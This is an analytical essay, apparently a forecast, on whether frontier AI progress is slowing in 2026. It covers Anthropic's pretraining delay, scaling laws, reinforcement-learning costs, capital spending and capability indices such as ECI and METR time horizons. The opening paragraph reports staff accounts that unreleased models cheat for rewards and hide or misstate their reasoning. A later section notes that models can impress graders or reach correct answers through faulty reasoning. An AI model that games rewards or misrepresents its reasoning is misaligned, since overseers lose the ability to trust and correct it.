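The best evidence that releases could become rarer comes from staff. On 24 November the news site Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Will Be Able To Trick Us*, they told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything the public can use, and have trouble controlling them. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for rewards, and some advanced models appear to hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. Staff have discussed keeping future models internal or limiting them to selected businesses and researchers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some want training to stop altogether. Spokespeople for both companies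 told Axios that releases might slow down, though Anthropic's added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The timing of Axios's report makes it more persuasive. Axios published it a week after GPT-6.2 Astra and about two weeks after Fable 5.2, when the gap between public and internal models should have been unusually small. OpenAI's loss figures also include an internal model that is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. This evidence suggests that the gap is large, but not that it is growing, because Astra and Mythos also spent a month or more inside their companies before release. Showing growth would require a comparable measure of the lead of today's unreleased models, which the accounts of Axios's report don't give.

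A wider gap would also be weak evidence on whether research has slowed. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies might withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The unreleased models' mathematical results fit his prediction better than they fit a general slowdown.

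Sceptics of Anthropic's delay note that outsiders never saw the original schedule. In the comments under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether the delay is "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the next few weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Other readers reply that a public lie would invite an employee to expose it, and that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, points out that Anthropic has moved researchers to safety work, which it would not need to do just for show.

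These replies make an outright lie unlikely, but Archimedes's suggestion could be right even if nobody lied. Anthropic could have moved the date as Amodei described and still have lost little, if the chips had other useful work to do in December. Evaluators inside the company might be able to settle the question by seeing what the chips were running, but thezvi, reviewing Amodei's second essay, reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies also lack information about each other. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

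Some people suspect a commercial motive. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale among the readings of the September essay, although he takes Amodei at his word. The second essay came eleven days after the shares began trading, and WPXI reports that they rose 15.9% the day it appeared. The rise may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious loss.

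Another objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models while calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This proves little about Anthropic's pretraining delay, which came too late to affect those models. It is stronger evidence against a general retreat from releases. OpenAI dropped one top model and launched another within two months.

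Google's launches weaken that idea further. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto, but Google then released its Gemini 4 models. A rival that keeps launching can advance the public frontier by itself, and it makes waiting riskier for the others. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic in September as competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow so much that customers left for a more capable model.

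The pauses also did not cover all research. OpenAI's September pause applied to its most capable models, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, within days of the pause. Anthropic postponed one pretraining run, which does not prevent smaller experiments or further reinforcement learning on existing models. This work can improve the postponed run, so not all of the time is lost.

The delay could reasonably be considered serious, because many abilities first appear in large runs and six weeks is a long time in a close race. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. For a forecast of ability, however, it is better to compare the delay with the speed of progress, and the slowdown is probably real but small compared with the acceleration that came before it. METR's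 researchers estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, and believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI itself. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old speed.

### When a postponed run would reach the public

Withholding a release affects the public frontier immediately, and pausing reinforcement learning can delay an update within weeks. A pretraining delay takes much longer to have an effect. On Astra's rough eight-month schedule, starting on 1 January means a launch around 1 September 2027, while starting on 20 November would have meant a launch around 20 July. Until July, the public would have had nothing from that run either way. Between then and the September launch, the best public Claude would be weaker than it would otherwise have been.

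The delay could be shorter than six weeks. Anthropic can use the extra time to prepare its data, test its methods on small models and fix problems that would have interrupted the run. If this saves two weeks, the launch would come around 18 August, four weeks late. Gaps between records vary by much more than that, so nobody could detect the shift from release dates alone. Tougher safety tests at the end could just as easily add the two weeks back.

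Updates to existing models would further hide the delay. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a company can still gain without announcing a new generation, and Anthropic could improve its own models this way if its hold on releases allows it. Scores would then keep rising through spring 2027, and the only sign of the postponement would be a larger jump that came a little late. Google or OpenAI might also set the next record first. Whether Anthropic's pretraining begins in January is therefore better evidence about its best model in autumn 2027 than anything it launches before the summer.

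## Compute, training methods and money behind the next generation

Anthropic's six-week delay matters to a forecast only if the postponed training run would have produced a much better model. Some researchers doubt that large runs still yield such large improvements. Others think they do, but expect the runs to become too expensive.

### Why equal gains cost ever more compute

Developers plan large runs with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training it. The simplest one relates the loss, the measure of prediction error behind OpenAI's perplexity proposal, to compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

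L = a · C^(−α)

In the equation L = aC^(−α), L is the loss, C is compute, and a and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from past runs. Dividing the equation for one run by that for another gives L₂/L₁ = (C₂/C₁)^(−α). The percentage fall in loss depends only on how many times more compute the second run uses, so repeating that percentage fall requires multiplying compute by the same factor again.

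Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a similar relationship for general ability. In Epoch's data, a model's ECI score rises by about 15 points when training compute increases tenfold (6.5 points per unit of natural log, and 6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15). If a company has spent $100 million on computing for one training run, then at constant prices a run that produces a model about 15 points better would cost $1 billion, and one that produces a model about 30 points better would cost $10 billion.

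Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing inputs. It would end if extra compute stopped helping, or if companies ran out of money, chips or power to keep multiplying compute, even if the scaling law still held. People who say AI has "hit a wall" often don't specify which they mean.

### The wall of 2024 and the models that followed

Reports in late 2024 of disappointing training runs persuaded many people that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of scaling, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that researchers were now looking for the next thing. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him but argues that it was premature to declare scaling dead.

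GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to support the pessimists. OpenAI pretrained it with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that the company had to train across several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for output. Yet the model was weak at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this "a big disaster".

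In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, however, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as a scaling law predicted, or slightly better. The prediction was based on eight Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months of 2024, a period short enough that training methods probably changed little. Pretraining still worked, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

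Training reasoning models was cheaper. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures for the saving. Developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. With the new techniques, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

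Epoch concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, mainly because it was short of time. Using the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

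GPT-5 caused the same confusion as GPT-4.5. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* reports that people in Washington quickly decided that the model had failed and that AI would not improve much more, but it rates the model's reasoning versions as the best in their classes. Training compute had fallen while ability rose, so a forecaster who tracked only compute would have wrongly predicted a decline in ability.

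Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. Post-training had grown so fast that it would soon be a large part of the total cost, and Epoch thought this growth could not last much more than a year. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders have had little data since 2024 on any model's training compute.

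### Toby Ord's argument and Epoch's reply

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that the newer methods will also become too expensive to scale. His November 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

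Increasing reinforcement learning was inexpensive while companies used little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before this inexpensive growth ended. After that, companies would have to rely on longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use.

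In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts appreciable slowing from 2027, but only "a bit" in 2026, because reinforcement learning still had some room to grow and more compute was coming. The strong releases of 2026 are therefore consistent with his prediction.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need longer reasoning, but questions the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and better training methods can change those slopes. In one study of smaller models, scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute under one reinforcement learning method as under another. If a new method doubled the slope on Ord's chart, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times.

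Epoch also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate.

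This answers only part of Ord's argument, because setting a new record depends on the cost of solving the hardest problems a model can solve, not the cost of matching last year's best. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Both sides can therefore be right, because they are talking about different costs.

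Comparing what models and people cost gives better evidence against Ord. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a human on tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, and that this share has not risen. If so, companies could spend about 30 times as much per task before a person became cheaper.

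Astra's figures also suggest that not all recent gains come from longer reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a computer-use test while taking about 47% less time per task. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, a third of GPT-4.5's price. Time and price are imperfect guides to compute, but both would probably be rising if Ord's slowdown had already begun. His forecast for 2027 remains plausible, though the 10,000-fold figure is too uncertain to use for estimating the size of the slowdown.

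### Money, chips and power

Spending is still growing quickly. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect capital expenditure of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that the four companies' plans rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then narrowed to $720–740 billion in October.

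The small dip in October came from supply delays rather than weaker demand. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering data-center capacity. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

Companies are closer to a limit on how much they can fund from their own operations. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the same four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending reached $556.9 billion while their operations generated $542.9 billion, the first shortfall since 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Alphabet now plans to sell $85 billion of new shares and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

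LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that spending by the largest data-center operators could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. But PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52% of fund managers in the bank's November survey expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months. A cut in spring 2027 would probably have little effect on that year's models, because companies will train most of them on chips they have already installed or ordered.

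In the long run, the supply of chips limits how fast training compute can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only by using a larger share of it. They have some room to do so, since by one estimate only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If growth in training compute slowed to 3.3-fold a year, its yearly contribution to ECI would fall from 9 or 10 points to about 8, based on the 6.5-point slope. That drop would be hard to notice in a single year's releases.

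Memory could limit how widely people use the models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier agents at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* still predicts a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with a lot of text at once. Long attempts at a mathematical proof often require this, so a shortage could make them more expensive even if models kept improving.

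Companies also need building sites and enough electricity. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancellations over three years totaled $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four largest spenders plan for 2026 alone. So far, these limits have slowed the expansion only slightly.

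### How far better methods could replace compute

If training compute stopped growing, progress would depend mostly on algorithmic efficiency. An efficiency gain of 3x a year means a developer needs only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5x to 10x a year. The last column below converts them to ECI points with the 6.5-point slope, assuming that compute stays flat and that an efficiency gain raises ECI as much as the same multiple of compute would.

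| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5x | 2.6 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5x | 6.0 |
| Pretraining, older general estimate | 3x | 7.1 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 8.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10x | 15.0 |

On the middle estimates, better methods contribute slightly less to progress than growing compute does, so progress would slow by somewhat more than half if compute stopped growing. On the highest estimate of what methods contribute, most progress would continue. This uncertainty affects a forecast far more than a six-week delay does.

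Efficiency gains might also slow if compute growth did. Methods have improved faster for large models than for small ones, perhaps because some improvements only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new method brings no benefit until there is enough compute to use it. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that researchers may have focused on methods for large runs because compute was growing, and could have found other methods if it had not been.

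### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, which could make up for slower growth in other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much help would be enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

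They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each additional ECI point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The best available figure is lower, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI coding tools had no clear effect on productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own estimates.

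They also believe the gain per point is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Later models could therefore reach the threshold, unless a shortage of compute for experiments holds researchers back.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year doesn't settle whether AI progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be fast without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. It is reasonable to expect AI's help to offset part of any slowdown in compute in 2027, but there is not enough evidence to assume a runaway acceleration.

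### Why mathematics may gain more than other fields

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. In mathematics, a developer can collect a model's attempts at a problem with a known answer and reward the ones that reach it, or use the proof checker Lean to check whole proofs. The developer can repeat this millions of times without paying anyone to grade the work. Business plans and history essays have no such check, so they need human graders, who are slow and disagree with each other. A model may also learn to impress the graders without getting better at the task.

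Cunningham and colleagues therefore think acceleration is more likely to come first in fields such as mathematics and software. They suggest AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields advance slowly. AI research also includes many checkable tasks, such as making a program run faster, so AI may be especially good at finding the improvements that also help mathematics.

Developers probably also had room to do more reinforcement learning in mathematics. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that since o1 and o3, they had put much of their effort into extending it to new fields rather than pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and coding.

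But reinforcement learning can be expensive even where answers are easy to check, since Ord's estimate of a 10,000-fold cost comes from a mathematics test. Ord points out that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does. A model may reason for hours and learn only whether its final answer was right. On harder problems, if a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the developer pays for all 1,000 to get one success to reward. If it never succeeds, checking the answers teaches it nothing. Developers can add easier problems as stepping stones, but a person or another model has to find suitable ones.

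Checking an answer doesn't check the argument behind it, so a model can earn a reward for reaching a correct number through faulty reasoning. Lean prevents this, but only after someone has correctly translated the problem into its language. No program can check whether a new question is worth asking. Reinforcement learning should therefore help most with precisely stated problems, and much less with choosing which problems to work on or developing the concepts for a new theory.

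## Whether combined capability scores show a slowdown

If rising costs or company caution had already slowed AI, the slowdown would show most clearly in a measure that covers many skills over several years. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish models. Three series cover longer periods by combining many tests or tasks: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons and the Artificial Analysis index. Only the ECI still gives a readable trend for 2026, and it shows no slowdown up to the summer.

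### How the ECI puts old and new tests on one scale

The ECI describes each model by one number, its capability C, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty D and its steepness a. The score it predicts for a model on a benchmark is a logistic function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 160 should then score 88%, a model at 170 about 98%, and a model at 175 about 99%. Going from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points to the score, while going from 170 to 175 adds only about one.

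Epoch estimates all these numbers together from every result it has. Old and new benchmarks can share a scale because some models have taken both. If GPT-4 and GPT-5 took an older test, and GPT-5 and a 2026 model took a harder one, GPT-5's results show how much harder the second test is. Epoch can then compare GPT-4 with the 2026 model, although they never took the same test.

The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scales the other scores accordingly. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the index has no maximum.

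The method works badly when few hard tests remain. If the best models score 98% or 99% on most benchmarks, a large difference in capability changes only a handful of answers, and the estimate depends on the few tests that the models still fail. Estimates are already less precise at the top of the scale. In Epoch's data from September 2026, the 90% confidence interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. This is partly because Epoch fixes GPT-5's score, which keeps the intervals of similar models narrow, but a shortage of hard tests would also widen the intervals of the strongest models.

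Companies can add harder tests of their own. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes how Anthropic applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview using both internal and external benchmarks. A company could use the same approach to track its best internal models during a long gap between launches. But outsiders would have to trust its choice of tests, and its scores would not be directly comparable with Epoch's.

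### Two growth rates that are easy to misread

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how fast the best ECI score rises. The first, from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, uses data up to December 2025. Epoch fitted two straight lines joined at the date that gave the best fit, 8 April 2024. The fitted score rises by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The date is uncertain by more than a year, and the 90% interval for the later rate is 13 to 18 points a year.

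The second estimate uses data from 1 September 2026 and separates models by type. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and another to record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6.

The change from 15.5 to 14 mostly reflects how the two methods fit their lines, rather than a slowdown. The line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Epoch's first method could not show a jump because its two lines had to meet, so it probably counted some of the jump as part of the steeper slope. The second method counts the jump separately. Its estimate of 14 points is also well inside the first estimate's interval.

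Splitting the reasoning period in two gives a more direct check. The record rose 13.4 points in the 329 days from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or just under 15 points a year in both cases. These rates depend heavily on which models are the endpoints, but the full series is consistent with them, since none of the 13 record-setting reasoning models is much more than two points from Epoch's line.

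### Why more launches can look like faster progress

Although a straight line fits the scores since 2024, progress could still be speeding up gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a machine-learning test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

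Epoch compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but forecasts badly. Epoch chose its main criterion, the forecast error over the next six months, before running the comparison.

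It also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice can create a trend that isn't there:

| Preparation | What Epoch fits | How launch frequency can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Record on release | Only models that beat every earlier one | Busy periods supply more points |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Busy periods supply more points |
| Daily best | The highest score available on each day, flat between records | Shorter gaps raise the line |
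| Daily interpolated | A sloping line between one record and the next | Little effect |

The third row is the most misleading. Suppose capability rises steadily by 14 points a year and a new record appears every 100 days. The best public score is then 3.8 points below current capability just before each launch, and 1.9 points below it on an average day. If records start to appear every 50 days, the average shortfall drops to about one point, so the daily-best line gains an extra point although capability is growing no faster. Interpolation removes this false speed-up because it joins the records with sloped lines, and under steady progress their slope is the same however often records appear.

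The same error works in reverse, which matters more for 2027. If companies go back from 50-day gaps to 100-day gaps, the daily-best line will lose about a point and seem to slow. Interpolation can correct this only after the next record is set, because the sloping line has to end at that record.

Epoch reached the same broad conclusions with all four preparations. The ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index had all accelerated compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.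 It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

### The result for mathematics

The general ECI can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than other skills. Epoch also publishes a mathematics version of the ECI, scaled to the same level as the general one, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Only the gap between a model's two scores shows whether it is relatively strong or weak in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had usually scored lower on mathematics than their general ECI would suggest, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point. A new general record from Anthropic is therefore not necessarily a record in mathematics.

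For the acceleration study, Epoch built a separate index using models' answers to individual problems. It combined MATH Level 5, practice papers for the AIME competition, all four tiers of FrontierMath and results from MathArena, a site that tests models on competition problems. The formula has the same logistic form as the ECI's but gives each problem its own difficulty and steepness. On this index, too, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

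That is good evidence that mathematical ability accelerated between 2023 and early 2026, at least on problems with checkable answers, but weaker evidence about what happens next. The index needs problems that the best models still get wrong, and its main source of them, FrontierMath's hardest tier, had few left by September. If Epoch continues the index with the same problems, it could flatten even if models keep improving.

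### What the November models would have to score

Epoch's September data, which cover models released by 13 August, put Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, settling an earlier doubt at least for now. No later model in the data beats Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, score about one point lower. By mid-August, the record was two points below Epoch's line, or about seven weeks behind. But the record was only 65 days old, and any record falls behind a rising line until a new model beats it.

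The line is a forecast that can be tested against the autumn models' scores. Epoch also gives a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next record should fall nine times out of ten.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Score on the line | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 168.2 | 164.7–174.3 |

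Fable 5.2 would have to score 5.4 points more than Fable 5 to be exactly on trend, and about two points more to stay within the interval. Both scores should come from the same edition of the index, since Epoch's recalculations can change older models' scores by about a point.

The width of the interval limits what one score can show. If progress had stopped completely after Fable 5, a model that barely beat it would have fallen below the interval from mid-September onward. If progress had halved, to seven points a year, a record on that slower path would have stayed inside the interval until around mid-December. It would therefore take at least about half a year to detect a halving with the ECI, and longer to detect a milder slowdown. A run of records that all fall below the line would be better evidence of a slowdown than any single model's score.

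### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. In the METR data that Epoch used for its first estimate, the horizon was 22 minutes for o1-preview, released in September 2024, and 91 minutes for o3, released seven months later. Epoch found that the horizon's growth had also sped up, by 40%, in October 2024.

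METR can locate the 50% point only with tasks long enough for the model to fail many of them. By mid-2026, the best models' horizons had reached the end of the range METR's tasks covered. Beyond that range, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, so one more success or failure can move it by hours. Even in the middle of the range, the estimates were rough, with an interval of 46 to 163 minutes for o3. A missing or flat value since then reflects the limits of the tasks. METR can fix this by adding longer tasks, but it then has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

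The ECI gives a rough idea of how time horizons might have grown. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so at 14 points a year, horizons would double about every four months. The straight line on the ECI chart is therefore compatible with exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. But nobody can check whether the relationship still holds above the range of METR's tasks, so it can't safely be used to estimate the horizon in late 2026.

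### Artificial Analysis and its changing index

The Artificial Analysis index covers the November models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* confirms that Fable 5.2 scored 65, which put it ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. But Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 66 in early September. Someone who plotted the two scores together would conclude that Anthropic's best model had become slightly worse.

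The index changed in between. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Artificial Analysis brought out two new versions within about a week in September, because the field was moving too fast to wait for a larger update. The first added new tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which models had reached saturation. The second added tests of command-line work and office automation. Artificial Analysis also raised the share of private test material from 20% to 45%, to make it harder for models to succeed through memorised answers. The same two models received very different scores:

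| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Artificial Analysis now gives OpenAI's original GPT-6 Astra a score of 57, its fourth in three months.

The ECI connects tests through shared models, but Astra alone can't reliably link the versions of this index, because each new version changes the balance of skills, and Fable 5.1 was better at knowledge-heavy work while Astra was better at automation. Fable 5.2 is eight points ahead of Astra on the current version. If Fable 5.1 would still tie with Astra there, as it did on version 4.3, Anthropic gained eight points in ten weeks. If it would still lead by five, as it did on version 4.1.1, Anthropic gained only three.

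Scores are safer to compare within one version of the index. On version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50 and Fable 5.1, about twelve weeks later, scored 53. On the current version, GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than the original Astra, which came about eleven weeks earlier. So both companies were still improving their top models in the autumn. But because the two gains come from different companies and different versions of the index, they can't show whether the pace of improvement rose or fell.

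Safeguards can also lower a public model's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that when a safety filter blocked Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened on about 8% of the index's tasks, mainly science questions. As companies tighten their filters, public scores may fall further behind what the underlying models can do.

### Why a shrinking lead doesn't mean slower progress

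Some commentators take the narrow gap between the best models as a sign that progress is running out. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's calculation that the best model once scored 26% more on the ECI than the model at the 90th percentile and now scores only 6% more. Kedrosky adds that progress described as relentless acceleration is "a straight line (at best)". Both men draw a conclusion about business, that models are becoming interchangeable and will have to compete on price. A reader could easily infer from this that the leaders have no room left to improve and the others are catching up.

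Percentage leads are a poor basis for judging a slowdown, because the ECI has no meaningful zero. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the gaps in points would be the same but the percentage leads would be much larger. A constant ten-point lead would also shrink from 10% to about 6% as the trailing model's score rose from 100 to 160.

The lead has nevertheless shrunk in points too. Epoch's September data allow a comparison of each company's best model in mid-August 2025 and a year later:

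| Company | Best ECI, August 2025 | Best ECI, August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 | 9.2 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 156.4 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13.2 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 16.8 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 | 22.1 |

The leading company's margin over the second fell from 3.1 points to 0.8, and the gap between first and last fell from 17 points to about 7. These smaller gaps don't by themselves indicate a slowdown, because the top score rose by 12.5 points during the same year. The gaps shrank because Anthropic, Moonshot and Meta improved unusually fast, while OpenAI, the former leader, still gained almost 12 points.

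Saturation could also narrow the gap between scores. When several models get nearly everything right, the remaining tests can't show how far apart they are, and the intervals around the top scores are already much wider than the 0.8-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The ECI also covers only models that outsiders can test. If the leaders keep their best models internal while their rivals release everything, the lead measured by the ECI will shrink even if the leaders are actually pulling further ahead.

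A small lead could still slow progress later. If customers can switch to a model that is almost as good and much cheaper, the leaders will earn less from each new model and may struggle to pay for the next large training run. The effect would appear first in prices, profits and spending plans. It would appear in the ECI only once the leaders' own scores began to rise more slowly, however close their rivals were.

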